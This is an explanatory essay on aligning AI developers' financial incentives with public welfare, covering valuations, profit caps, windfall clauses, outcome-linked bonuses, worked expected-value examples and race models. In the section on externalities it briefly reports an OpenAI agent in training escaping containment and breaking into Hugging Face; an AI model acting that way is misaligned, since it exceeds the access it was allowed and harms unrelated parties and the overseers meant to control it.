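# Tying AI developers' rewards to public welfare: tools, track record and durability

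## What AI developers are rewarded for now

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their owners and staff earn most of their money from rises in the company's share price, but much of the good and harm their systems do affects people who own no shares. Philosophers, policy researchers and the developers themselves have proposed ways to tie developers' earnings more closely to these effects, and a few companies have tried some of them.

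### Who gets what

Investors in an AI developer make money mainly by selling their shares for more than they paid. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculates that buyers in Anthropic's private funding round of May and June 2026 paid the equivalent of $58.90 per ordinary share. In November the company first sold shares on a stock exchange, in an initial public offering (IPO) priced at $83 a share. The stock closed its first day at $97.17, valuing Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). On 3 December the price touched $122.14, double what the private buyers had paid about six months earlier, and ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put the company's value at nearly $2.2 trillion.

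Even this figure depends on which shares are counted. On the same day, *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, gave $1.57 trillion at almost the same share price. Dividing value by price gives about 13 billion shares for the lower figure and about 18 billion for the higher one. The higher count fits Lichtenberg's estimate of 16.9 billion shares before the November sale, counting options and convertible debt as if they had already become stock. A contract that takes effect at a certain market value should therefore define which shares count.

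OpenAI has no stock-market price yet. Its latest private valuation, from November, was reported as $1.25 trillion in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). A month later, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) described that figure as a reduced target, so it is less firm than a price set by daily public trading.

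These valuations rest on profits that investors expect. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, less than 0.2% of the $2.2 trillion valuation. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI made an operating loss in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion. A promise to give the public a share of annual profit would have yielded nothing from OpenAI in that quarter, although its investors held stock worth more than a trillion dollars.

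Executives' salaries are tiny compared with their equity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026). His salary doubled to $1.4 million in July 2026. He also holds about 240 million shares, so a one-dollar rise in the share price adds about $240 million to his wealth, roughly 170 times his new annual salary.

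Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that Dario Amodei's newer awards pay out in quarterly instalments after the IPO, provided that he and his sister Daniela, the company's president, stay. Neither condition is tied to public welfare. Each of the seven co-founders has pledged 80% of their stock to philanthropy, though the pledges are not legally binding. A founder who honours the pledge still keeps a fifth of any gain in the stock's value, and one who cares about the charity has a reason to want the other four fifths to grow too.

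Elon Musk's arrangement at SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, is stranger. Gerut reports two awards totalling 1.3 billion shares. Both depend on the company's market value, but one also requires a human colony on Mars and the other requires data centres in space. The awards show that a board can make an enormous payout depend on a non-financial goal. A board could choose a goal on Earth without doing anything legally new.

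Employees well below the executive level are also paid in shares. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, found that the company's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 people. IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian story, puts salaries at £87 million and company shares at £168 million. Pay varied widely, with AI researchers in the top band. Overall, about two thirds of what the staff received was stock, so an engineer deciding whether to raise a problem that could delay a launch also has a shareholder's financial stake in the decision.

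The public's gains and losses are harder to measure. Customers gain when a service is worth more to them than they pay for it, and this gain can be large when the service is cheap or free. Some workers find new or better jobs, while others lose theirs. Lost wages don't appear as a cost in the developer's accounts, and they may even accompany higher sales, since employers will pay more for software that lets them cut payroll. A system's failures also harm some people who never chose to use it.

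### What the share price leaves out

An externality is a benefit or harm that falls on people outside a deal and so doesn't affect the decision-maker's own payoff. For example, in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent that was still in training escaped and broke into Hugging Face, an unrelated website where people share AI models, IT之家 reports. Any time Hugging Face's engineers spent checking and repairing their systems was a cost of OpenAI's training run. Unless OpenAI paid for that time, Hugging Face bore the cost, and OpenAI had less reason to spend money on stronger containment.

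Externalities can also be positive. A developer that publishes a method for catching dangerous behaviour helps its rivals' customers, who pay it nothing. It therefore has too little incentive to do the research, and even less to publish the results.

AI developers do bear part of the harm they cause. Victims sue, customers leave, regulators impose fines, and investors who fear any of this sell their shares. These pressures work tolerably well when a court can trace the damage to one developer and the developer can afford to pay for it. They work badly for diffuse harm, such as thousands of people each losing a little income. They also fail for very large harm, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a disaster that costs the world three trillion dollars would bankrupt the company, its investors would lose no more from one that costs ten trillion.

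Competition makes all this worse. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company warns it will lose to its rivals if it fails at that. He also thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. If he is right, raising money from the public gave Anthropic a reason to look less scrupulous than it is.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that benefit as the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term good. The directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. These duties shape what directors may and should consider, which can matter a good deal in a close decision, but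 they do not raise anyone's pay when the public does well or lower it when the public does badly.

### Three kinds of arrangement

Proposals to close the gap tend to travel together under words like "alignment" and "shared prosperity", but they do quite different things.

Under an outcome link, the developer earns more when the public does better and less when it does worse. One example would be a bonus pool that shrinks with every serious accident and grows as independent measures of safety improve. The developer then has a financial reason to improve public welfare, at least to the extent that the measure captures it.

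A profit share gives the public part of the developer's profits or shares, regardless of what else happens to the public. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has set one up by putting 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into what it calls the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At the December peak, that stake was worth about $103 billion. The same rise in the share price adds the same amount to the stake whether it happens because Claude helped to cure a disease or because Claude put a great many people out of work.

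A profit cap limits what investors can earn, with anything above the limit going elsewhere.

Profit shares and caps may give a developer no reason to act better. A company that must hand over 20% of its profits would keep $4 billion from a careful launch that earns $5 billion and $8 billion from a reckless one that earns $10 billion, so it would still prefer the reckless launch. A cap does not change the incentives of investors whose returns are well below it. Investors who have reached the cap gain nothing from further profit, which may make them less willing to take risks, but they also have no financial reason to prevent harm.

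Sharing or capping profits can still be worthwhile. If AI concentrates wealth as much as many of its builders expect, a $100 billion fund could do a lot for people who would otherwise get nothing, which is a good reason to want one. Sharing or capping may also improve conduct indirectly, since shares may carry votes and a founder with less to gain personally may find it easier to say no. But each of these effects needs its own argument, because negotiating a share of the profits does not, on the face of it, secure safer behaviour.

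### How the idea developed

The best-known early statement of the concern is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed human intelligence. Under his "common good principle", people should develop such machines only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The principle does not specify who would pay whom, but Bostrom suggested one practical version, in which a company would promise to share profits above some very high threshold with everyone.

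Companies and researchers then turned the principle into financial commitments. In 2019 OpenAI, until then a pure nonprofit, created a "capped-profit" company that limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. It dropped the limit when it restructured in 2025. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute developed Bostrom's suggestion into the windfall clause, a company's promise to give away a share of its profits if they ever become extremely large.

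Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, by calling for compulsory taxes instead of voluntary contributions. He expected AI to shift income from labour to the owners of companies and land, and he proposed taxing companies and land. Every company above a certain size would pay 2.5% of its market value each year, in shares, to an American Equity Fund. Private landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land each year, in cash. The fund would then distribute money and shares to every adult citizen annually. Altman started from about $50 trillion of American companies and $30 trillion of land, assumed both would double over a decade, and reduced the total to account for the effect of the tax itself. That gave each of 250 million adults around $13,500 a year.

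Paying in shares means the public would not have to wait for the companies to make profits. At the December 2026 valuations, 2.5% of Anthropic and OpenAI together comes to about $86 billion a year. That is far more than either could comfortably pay in cash, but a company can always issue stock. After ten years of giving up 2.5% annually, existing owners would hold about 78% of their original stake.

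Altman argued that the tax would align companies, investors and citizens, since all of them would prosper as the companies grew. It would give citizens a reason to want a higher share price, but it would give a company no new reason to care about citizens' jobs or safety. The company would owe the same 2.5% whether its value came from useful products or from costs it had pushed onto others. The plan is a large profit share, and it might make voters a little more reluctant to regulate a company whose stock pays part of their rent, unless the shares came with votes that citizens used.

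By 2026 the debate had moved on to public wealth funds, government-owned investment funds that would hold stakes in AI companies on citizens' behalf. Gerut notes that Musk made an individual pledge in October to give every child in America some of his SpaceX stock. This would also be a profit share, though one made at his own discretion.

### The tools compared

The table sorts the main tools by where the money comes from and what triggers its payment. Two tools fit this scheme only loosely, because votes involve no money and a dividend to citizens distributes money that another arrangement has already raised.

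| Tool | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers payment | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay tied to public measures | The company, and so its shareholders | Executives and staff | A measure of public welfare improves; pay falls if it worsens | Outcome link |
| Profit cap | Investors who reach the limit | A nonprofit or another named body | Returns pass the limit | Cap |
| Windfall clause | The developer | The public, usually through a trust or fund | Profits pass a very high threshold | Profit share |
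| Shares held by a public-benefit body | Existing owners, through a smaller stake | The body and the causes it funds | Dividends, or a sale of shares | Profit share |
| Votes held by a public-benefit body | Nobody directly | The body gains control but no money | None | None of the three |
| Public wealth fund | Companies or their owners, or taxpayers if the state buys the shares | The state, on citizens' behalf | A tax, gift or purchase, then returns on the shares | Profit share |
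| Citizens' dividend | The fund, or whoever pays a dedicated tax | Every resident or citizen equally | A regular date, with the amount set by a formula | Profit share, if AI profits or shares finance it |

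## Calculating whether a mechanism changes the developer's decision

A payment scheme changes what a developer does only if it changes which option pays best. An analyst can check this by listing the developer's options, calculating the expected payoff from each under the proposed terms, and finding the highest. The analyst also needs to calculate the expected benefit to the public from each option, because a scheme can change the developer's decision without making the public better off.

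### Launch now or wait a year

In this invented example, a developer has built a powerful new system and can either launch it now or spend a year making it safe. All amounts are in billions of dollars, and "the public" means everyone except the developer's owners.

| Choice and outcome | Probability | Developer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, success | 95% | +100 | +300 |
| Launch now, failure | 5% | 0 | −4,000 |
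| Wait a year | Certain | +80 | +290 |

An expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Launching gives the developer 0.95 × 100 = 95, against 80 for waiting. It gives the public 0.95 × 300 − 0.05 × 4,000 = 85, against 290 for waiting. The developer gains 15 by launching and the public loses 205, so a developer that cares only about expected profit will launch.

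### Running the tools through the example

Under a levy that takes half of all profits, the developer keeps 47.5 if it launches now and 40 if it waits, so it still launches. The treasury collects some money, but the public still bears the whole risk of losing 4,000.

A 5% state shareholding does no better, because the other owners still expect more from launching (90.25) than from waiting (76). The treasury expects 4.75 from launching and 4 from waiting, so launching earns it 0.75 more, but waiting would leave the public 205 better off. A finance ministry that looked only at its returns would side with the other shareholders, a conflict of interest that comes with any public stake.

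A profit cap of 60 does change the decision. Waiting and a successful launch now both pay 60, but the launch succeeds only 95% of the time, so launching is worth 57. The developer waits because the extra risk no longer brings a higher payoff. The cap has to be below about 84 to have this effect. At 90, launching is worth 85.5 and waiting is worth 80, so the developer launches.

A windfall clause works like a profit cap, except that the developer keeps part of the profit above the threshold. If it promises away half of any profit above 80, a successful launch leaves it 90, or 85.5 on average after allowing for the chance of failure, so it launches. Waiting would pay better only if the developer promised away more than 79% of the profit above 80.

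A public-benefit body with a majority of the votes could order the company to wait, if its members considered the public's 205 as well as the company's 15. A citizens' dividend alone leaves the developer's 95 and 80 unchanged.

The remaining mechanism is the outcome link, which gives the developer a fraction *b* of whatever happens to the public, gains and losses alike. Launching is then worth 95 + 85*b* to the developer, and waiting is worth 80 + 290*b*. Waiting is worth more when 205*b* exceeds 15, which means *b* must be above 15/205, or about 7%. At 8%, the public pays the developer 23.2 for waiting, which is small compared with the improvement of 205.

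At 8%, a developer whose launch fails owes the public 320 when its product has earned nothing. Suppose the contract prevents this by saying that the bonus can never fall below zero. Launching is now worth 95 + 285*b*, because the public's loss no longer counts, and waiting is still worth 80 + 290*b*. The two bonuses differ by only 5*b*, so waiting is worth more only if *b* exceeds 3. The public would have to pay the developer more than 300% of its own gain, or more than 870 for a benefit of 290. The floor therefore makes the link useless, even though the two contracts pay the same whenever things go well.

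### Limited liability

Even if a contract sets no floor, company law does, because limited liability stops shareholders from losing more than their stake. Suppose the developer has reserves of 100 and a bonus of 8%. If a launch fails, it loses those 100 and leaves the other 220 it owes unpaid. Launching is worth 112.8 to the developer and waiting is worth 103.2, so it launches.

Shavell (2005) analysed this problem for parties whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Such parties engage in dangerous activities too often and take too little care when they do. An AI developer could make both mistakes, by building a system it should not have built and by skipping the year of safety work.

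If the only tool is a penalty for failure, the penalty must exceed 300 to deter the launch, because a 5% chance of losing 300 cancels the 15 that launching gains. Since 300 is far less than the 4,000 the public loses, the penalty could deter a developer with large reserves that still couldn't pay for all the damage. But the required penalty grows quickly as the disaster gets rarer, and would have to exceed 1,900 if the probability of failure were 1%. A threat to collect money afterwards therefore works worst for rare, enormous harms.

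Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar result in a model of one developer deciding how widely to release an algorithm. If the state charges the developer for all the harm the algorithm turns out to do to other people, and the developer and the state agree about the odds, the developer tests and releases the algorithm exactly as a planner acting for society would. This no longer holds if the charge is capped at the developer's sales revenue, because the developer then ignores any harm above the cap.

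One remedy is to charge the developer in advance. In the launch-or-wait example, a fee of just over 15 for launching early makes waiting more profitable, and nobody has to collect anything from a ruined company. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, when revenue limits what the state can collect, charges set in advance lead to the right decision about final release but the wrong amount of early testing. They prefer that a regulator require a trial on a limited number of users and use the results to decide whether to allow wider release. This still works under limited liability because it relies on permission rather than payment.

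### Why a proportional levy leaves the ranking alone

The 50% levy fails for the same reason as the 20% profit share in the earlier comparison of a careful and a reckless launch. It takes the same fraction of the developer's return from every option, so the most profitable option stays the most profitable. A state holding of ordinary shares has the same effect.

Economists have studied how such taxes affect risk-taking since at least Domar and Musgrave's *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking* (1944). More recently, *Limited Liability, Asymmetric Taxation, and Risk Taking* (Ewert and Niemann, 2010) models an investor who chooses how much risk to run. The expected return rises with risk up to a peak and then falls, and a proportional tax lowers the whole curve without moving the peak.

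This neutrality depends on two conditions. First, the state must share losses at the same rate as profits. If a failed launch in the example instead costs the developer 200 of its own money, launching is worth 85 before any levy, still more than the 80 from waiting. With a 50% levy that refunds half of losses, launching is worth 42.5 and waiting 40, so the developer launches. Without the refund, launching is worth only 37.5, so the developer waits. A levy that taxes profits without refunding losses therefore discourages risk. Ewert and Niemann show that such a levy can exactly offset the extra risk-taking that limited liability encourages. But their benchmark is the risk that a fully liable investor would choose for private gain, which leaves out harm to outsiders.

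The second condition is that the developer cares only about the average result. A cautious owner also dislikes the spread between good and bad results, and a levy with full refunds narrows that spread. As Hlouskova and Tsigaris (2021) describe in *Capital income taxation under full loss offset provisions*, it is well established that a risk-averse investor may respond by taking more risk. A nervous founder might be more willing to launch once the state had agreed to absorb half of any loss.

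### Adding a rival

Now suppose a rival has the same risky system and will launch it whatever the first developer does. If the first developer waits, it loses customers and earns 30 instead of 80, while launching is still worth 95. The public faces the same danger either way, and its expected payoff is 85.

The table shows what the developer expects under each set of terms, with the bonus set at 10% of the public's result.

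| Terms on this developer alone | Launch | Wait, no rival | Wait, rival launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 80 | 30 |
| 50% levy | 47.5 | 40 | 15 |
| 5% state holding | 90.25 | 76 | 28.5 |
| Cap at 60 | 57 | **60** | 30 |
| 10% bonus, losses included | 103.5 | **109** | 38.5 |
| 10% bonus, never below zero | 123.5 | 109 | 58.5 |

The two bold figures mark the only cases where waiting is worth more than launching, and with the rival present, launching is worth more in both. Under the cap, launching is then worth 57 and waiting 30. The bonus fails because the developer's choice no longer affects the public's result, so it adds 85*b* to both options and launching stays ahead by 65 however large *b* is. A cap below about 32 would still make this developer wait, but the rival would launch anyway and the public would gain nothing.

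Terms that bind both developers can restore the first result. Suppose the cap of 60 applies to both, and each would earn 80 before the cap if both waited. A developer that expects its rival to wait gets 60 by waiting and 57 by launching, so it waits, and the public gets 290. Giving both a bonus above 7%, losses included, has the same effect.

However, a developer that expects its rival to launch compares 57 with 30 and launches too. The situation is stable if both wait or if both launch, and which one happens depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Common terms therefore work best when each can check what the other is doing. A rule that forbade either developer to launch early would not depend on these expectations, but someone would still have to enforce it.

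The cap also works better than the bonus when a launch could earn more. If a developer that launched alone could take its rival's customers and earn 150, launching would be worth 142.5, and the bonus would have to rise above 30% to prevent it. Under the cap, launching would still be worth only 57.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar result in a richer model. Two firms choose how fast to improve their systems while safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading system gets ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable pattern of the kind they mainly study. At intermediate levels, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and at high levels it is no longer stable for both firms to race. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms bore some of society's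 losses as well as their own. An outcome link on both firms would make them bear some of those losses. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer builds a bigger lead before its rival responds.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified AI race, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. If each player always makes the same choice, the game's payoffs make mutual safety and mutual recklessness both stable when the maximum risk of disaster is between about 52% and 92%. Below that range, only recklessness is stable. Expecting others to be reckless could therefore keep a race going even at risks that would make everyone prefer to stop.

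Binding every developer also means binding those in other countries. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). His argument assumes that racing is the best response whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing endangers the racer too and makes its opponents more likely to race.

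The second half of that reply seems stronger the more a disaster would hurt everyone, because a developer gains little safety by staying out if its rival's failure would ruin it anyway. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), once enough firms compete, each keeps racing towards human-level AI even though reaching it has a negative expected value. But if one side's restraint would make the other slow down, the example's assumption that the rival's behaviour is fixed is too pessimistic.

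### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how rivalry erodes safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

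A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is a parameter called enmity. At zero enmity, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because its system must work for the victory to count. But with *n* equal teams it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

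*se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

When μ is 1, two bitter rivals each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five bitter rivals, it is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. A larger μ also helps, because skill then matters more and teams gain less by cutting corners.

Disaster is more likely when every team knows every other team's capability, because the leading team then takes only as much care as its lead allows. For the two bitter rivals, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Adding teams also increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely.

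Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Payments could also reduce it, depending on who receives them. If two developers care only about profit and the loser gets nothing, enmity is 1. Requiring the winner to give 20% of its profits to the public still leaves the loser with nothing, so safety stays at 0.5. If the 20% goes to the losing developer instead, a rival's success is worth a quarter as much to each developer as its own (20 against 80). Enmity falls to 0.75, safety rises to 0.67, and the chance of disaster drops from 50% to 33%, even though the public receives none of the money. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study firms that can promise to give away part of a windfall.

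In this deliberately simple model, each team chooses its level of safety once, less safety always means more speed, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The teams' payoffs don't include harm to the public. The model explains why rivalry reduces safety, but its percentages are not forecasts.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the same idea more realistically. Three developers decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The first to arrive is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. The model assumes a starting point where each developer spends half its computing power this way and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If one developer almost stops, the other two cut their share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Applying the same limit to all three lowers the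 risk to 6%, so one developer's restraint achieves about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would.

That is better than the zero in the launch-or-wait example, where the rival doesn't react at all. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful still. According to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the University of Chicago's account of their work, a firm that commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, provided they believe the commitment. Gan warns that rivals may even speed up after a small act of restraint if the prize is modest compared with what each developer keeps regardless of who wins.

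Gan's model also helps to distinguish tools that would slow the race from those that would not. Shrinking the winner's prize from half of the industry's total value to a quarter cuts research from 50% of computing power to about 8%, and the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. A flat levy on every developer's whole value would leave the winner's proportion unchanged and so would not slow the race. A cap or steep levy that fell mainly on the winner's extra profit would reduce that proportion. The figures depend on the assumed scenario, but the difference between the two kinds of levy follows from the structure of the model.

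### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that everyone knows the chance of failure. If the developer instead sincerely believes it is 1%, it values launching at 99 and expects the public to get 257 from it. The bonus must then exceed 58% before waiting looks better to the developer, compared with 7% when it accepted the 5% figure. An outcome link's effect depends on the developer's own beliefs, and the people building a system may well be more optimistic than everyone else. The state cannot simply ask them for their estimate and adjust the charge, because they would have a reason to misreport it, as Guerreiro and colleagues point out.

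The cap of 60 still narrowly deters this optimistic developer, who expects 59.4 from launching and 60 from waiting. But the cap makes the developer avoid risk whether or not the risk is worth taking. If the true chance of failure were 0.1%, launching would be worth 295.7 to the public and waiting only 290, yet the capped developer would still wait. A bonus tied to the public's result would let this launch go ahead.

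The example also treats the developer as a single person. A cap on investors' returns doesn't change the incentives of an executive whose own shares are uncapped, for whom launching is still worth 95 against 80 otherwise. Whoever designs the terms has to repeat the calculation for each group with significant influence over the launch.

Finally, the example assumes that the system already exists. Suppose instead that building it costs 70 and the developer knows the terms before it starts. With no terms, it expects to receive 95, so it builds. With a cap of 60 on what it receives, it would lose 10, so it doesn't build, and the public gets nothing instead of 85. A 50% levy on receipts also stops the project, since the remaining 47.5 doesn't cover the cost. A 50% levy on profit after costs, with losses refunded at the same rate, leaves the developer an expected 12.5, so the project goes ahead.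 A cap can avoid stopping the project if it applies only after investors have recovered their costs and earned a fair reward for the risk of failure. With costs of 70, though, the cap would have to stay below about 84 to make the developer wait, which leaves at most 14 for that reward.

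## Tying pay to measures of public welfare

In the launch-or-wait example, giving the developer 8% of the public's gains and losses was enough to make it wait. That calculation assumed everyone could see those gains and losses as a single figure. A real outcome link has to use something that statisticians or inspectors can count, and how well it works depends heavily on what they count.

### The terms of the contract

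Every candidate measure leaves something out.

| Measure | What it rewards | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | Products that raise total output | Who receives the income, and the value of free services |
| Median income | Gains that reach ordinary earners | People without work (if only earners count, laying off the low-paid raises the median) |
| Employment | Keeping people in jobs | What the jobs pay |
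| Health, such as deaths from a disease | Medical advances that reach patients | Harm outside medicine, and effects that take decades |
| Accident counts | Testing, containment and quick repairs | Accidents nobody reports, and disasters that have not happened yet |

The contract also needs a baseline. If the baseline is last year's result, a good year makes the next target harder, so staff who understand this will do less than they could. A fixed target avoids that problem but becomes outdated. If AI doubled economic growth, a contract that rewarded growth above 3% might pay out every year, regardless of what the company had contributed. The best baseline, where one exists, is a comparison group of similar people or places that the company's work did not affect.

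Annual bonuses suit effects that appear quickly. A worker who loses her job to software may need three years to find out whether she can earn as much again, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for longer. Waiting five years to measure the effects gives a more accurate result, but the executives may have left by then.

The bonus must be large enough that the risk of losing it outweighs what an executive would gain by ignoring it. Suppose she owns 0.1% of the developer in the launch-or-wait example. Launching early raises the expected value of her stake by $15 million, so a bonus that she loses if the launch fails must exceed $300 million, or 0.1% of the penalty that would deter the whole company. A board could instead attach a safety condition to her shares, much as SpaceX made Elon Musk's conditional on a Mars colony. This helps when an accident hurts the public but leaves the share price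 intact. It adds nothing in the example, because failure already makes the shares worthless.

Finally, the contract should specify whether the company can take pay back, since a bonus that can never fall below zero does almost nothing to deter a rare disaster. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies, which now include Anthropic, to recover certain executive bonuses after correcting faulty accounts. The rule covers only pay based on financial results, but a company could write a similar clause for accidents. Withholding the bonus for several years is safer than reclaiming it, because the executive can't spend the money in the meantime.

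### One company in a national index

Suppose national income grows by 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points due to luck. By acting carefully, a developer can add 0.05 points to growth, which is worth $15 billion in a $30 trillion economy. The developer's executives earn a bonus whenever growth exceeds 2%. Acting carefully raises their chance of the bonus from 50% to 51%.

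Averaging over *n* years reduces the typical effect of luck to 2/√*n* points. The developer's contribution would be twice that size only after 6,400 years, when 2/√*n* falls to 0.025.

An executive who cared only about the average payout would still respond to the extra 1% if the bonus were big enough. But a bigger bonus also carries more risk. Under the 8% link in the launch-or-wait example, waiting raised the developer's expected bonus by $16.4 billion. If the 8% applied to changes in the whole national income, luck alone would move the payment by about $48 billion in a typical year, and investors would want compensation for bearing that risk.

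AI's effect on the economy may eventually be large enough to distinguish from noise. Even then, the index would reflect the work of every developer and all their customers, so a company that had done nothing useful would be paid along with the rest.

Measures closer to the company's conduct are much less noisy. A contract could count escapes from containment, such as the one that reached Hugging Face, or serious failures per million hours of use. But a developer that runs a 1% risk of catastrophe each year will avoid one in 99 years out of 100, so accident counts are a poor measure of the worst dangers. The company also usually collects these figures itself.

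### What is measured crowds out what is not

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a further difficulty in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Most jobs have several parts, and an employer can measure only some of them. If it pays for the measurable parts, staff will take time away from the others.

A simplified version of their model shows how much harm this can do. A safety team has two tasks: fixing known faults, which the company can count, and looking for unknown dangers, which it can't. Both are essential, so the value of the team's work is the days spent on one multiplied by the days spent on the other. On a fixed salary, the team willingly works 10 days a fortnight and splits them equally, as its manager asks, producing 5 × 5 = 25. The company then adds a bonus for each fault fixed. The team now works 12 days, spends them all on known faults and produces 12 × 0 = 0.

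Real engineers care about the uncounted work too, so the damage would normally be smaller. Even so, the harder it is to measure one important task, the weaker the bonus on the others should be, and sometimes it is best to have no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest having some people do the countable tasks for a bonus and others do the rest for a salary.

AI developers already tie much of the pay they offer to one measured result, the share price. On this theory, weakening that link might improve safety more than adding a safety bonus would.

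### Singapore's ministers

Singapore has tied its ministers' pay to several national statistics since 2011. The previous scheme rewarded GDP growth. Eugene Tan, a law professor at Singapore Management University, welcomed the new one as a move away from a "fixation with GDP figures" (Singapore Management University, 2012).

The new payment, called the National Bonus, gives equal weight to four indicators: growth in real median income, growth in real income at the 20th percentile (the level a fifth of earners fall below), unemployment and real GDP growth. Ministers receive nothing if the country misses the targets, three months' salary if it meets them and up to six if it far exceeds them (Chan 2026, *Question on political office holders' compensation ranges and bonuses*). An entry-level minister normally earns S$1.1 million a year, of which 65% is fixed and spread over 13 monthly payments.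 One month's salary is therefore about S$55,000, and the normal National Bonus makes up 15% of total pay. Teo (2018) explained in *Salary components of Ministers and Prime Minister* that the prime minister gets double the National Bonus in place of a personal performance bonus because nobody is in a position to assess him.

The first payment showed a weakness of averaging. In 2011 citizens' real median income fell by 0.6%, but unemployment was 3%, well within the target of 4.5%, and GDP grew by 4.9%, according to the blog If Only Singaporeans (2012). Ministers therefore received a bonus of 2.625 months' pay, close to the normal amount, according to the Public Service Division's *2011 National Bonus for Political Appointment Holders* (2012). A designer can prevent this by making one indicator a condition of any bonus.

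The targets also proved easy to meet. Teo reported that between 2013 and 2017 the bonus never fell below 3.4 months and averaged 4.1. The government agreed to tighten three of the targets only in September 2026. From January 2027 the target band for unemployment will fall from 4–4.5% to 3–3.5%, and both income targets will rise (Chan, 2026, *Ministerial Statement by Coordinating Minister for Public Services, Mr Chan Chun Sing*). The GDP target will ease from 3–5% to 2–4%, because the trade ministry expects a maturing economy to grow by only 2–3% a year.

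Two days later, Chan (2026) told parliament in *Speech by Minister Chan Chun Sing for Motion on Government's response* that the tighter targets would have cut the bonus by about a month's salary a year over the past decade, and that an entry-level minister who served throughout would have earned roughly S$550,000 less. Chan also said that the bonus had ranged from 0.75 to 5.6 months' salary since 2011, so it falls in bad years.

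Pritam Singh of the opposition Workers' Party raised a different objection, asking how far low earners' income growth should count towards the bonus if it comes from the progressive wage model, a government policy that sets minimum pay in certain jobs, rather than from productivity (Mothership, 2026). Low earners benefit either way, but ministers can raise this indicator by changing a rule, and the formula leaves out what the rule costs employers or customers.

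No one knows whether the bonus has changed any minister's decisions, because Singapore has no comparison group of ministers on a flat salary. The government is now studying a quality-of-life indicator, though Chan warned that "we must be careful not to make important only what we can measure."

### Growth targets and death ceilings in China

China offers better evidence on how people respond to targets, because hundreds of local governments have faced them at once, with promotion as the reward for officials. *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) found that faster economic growth made provincial leaders more likely to win promotion and less likely to lose office between 1979 and 1995.

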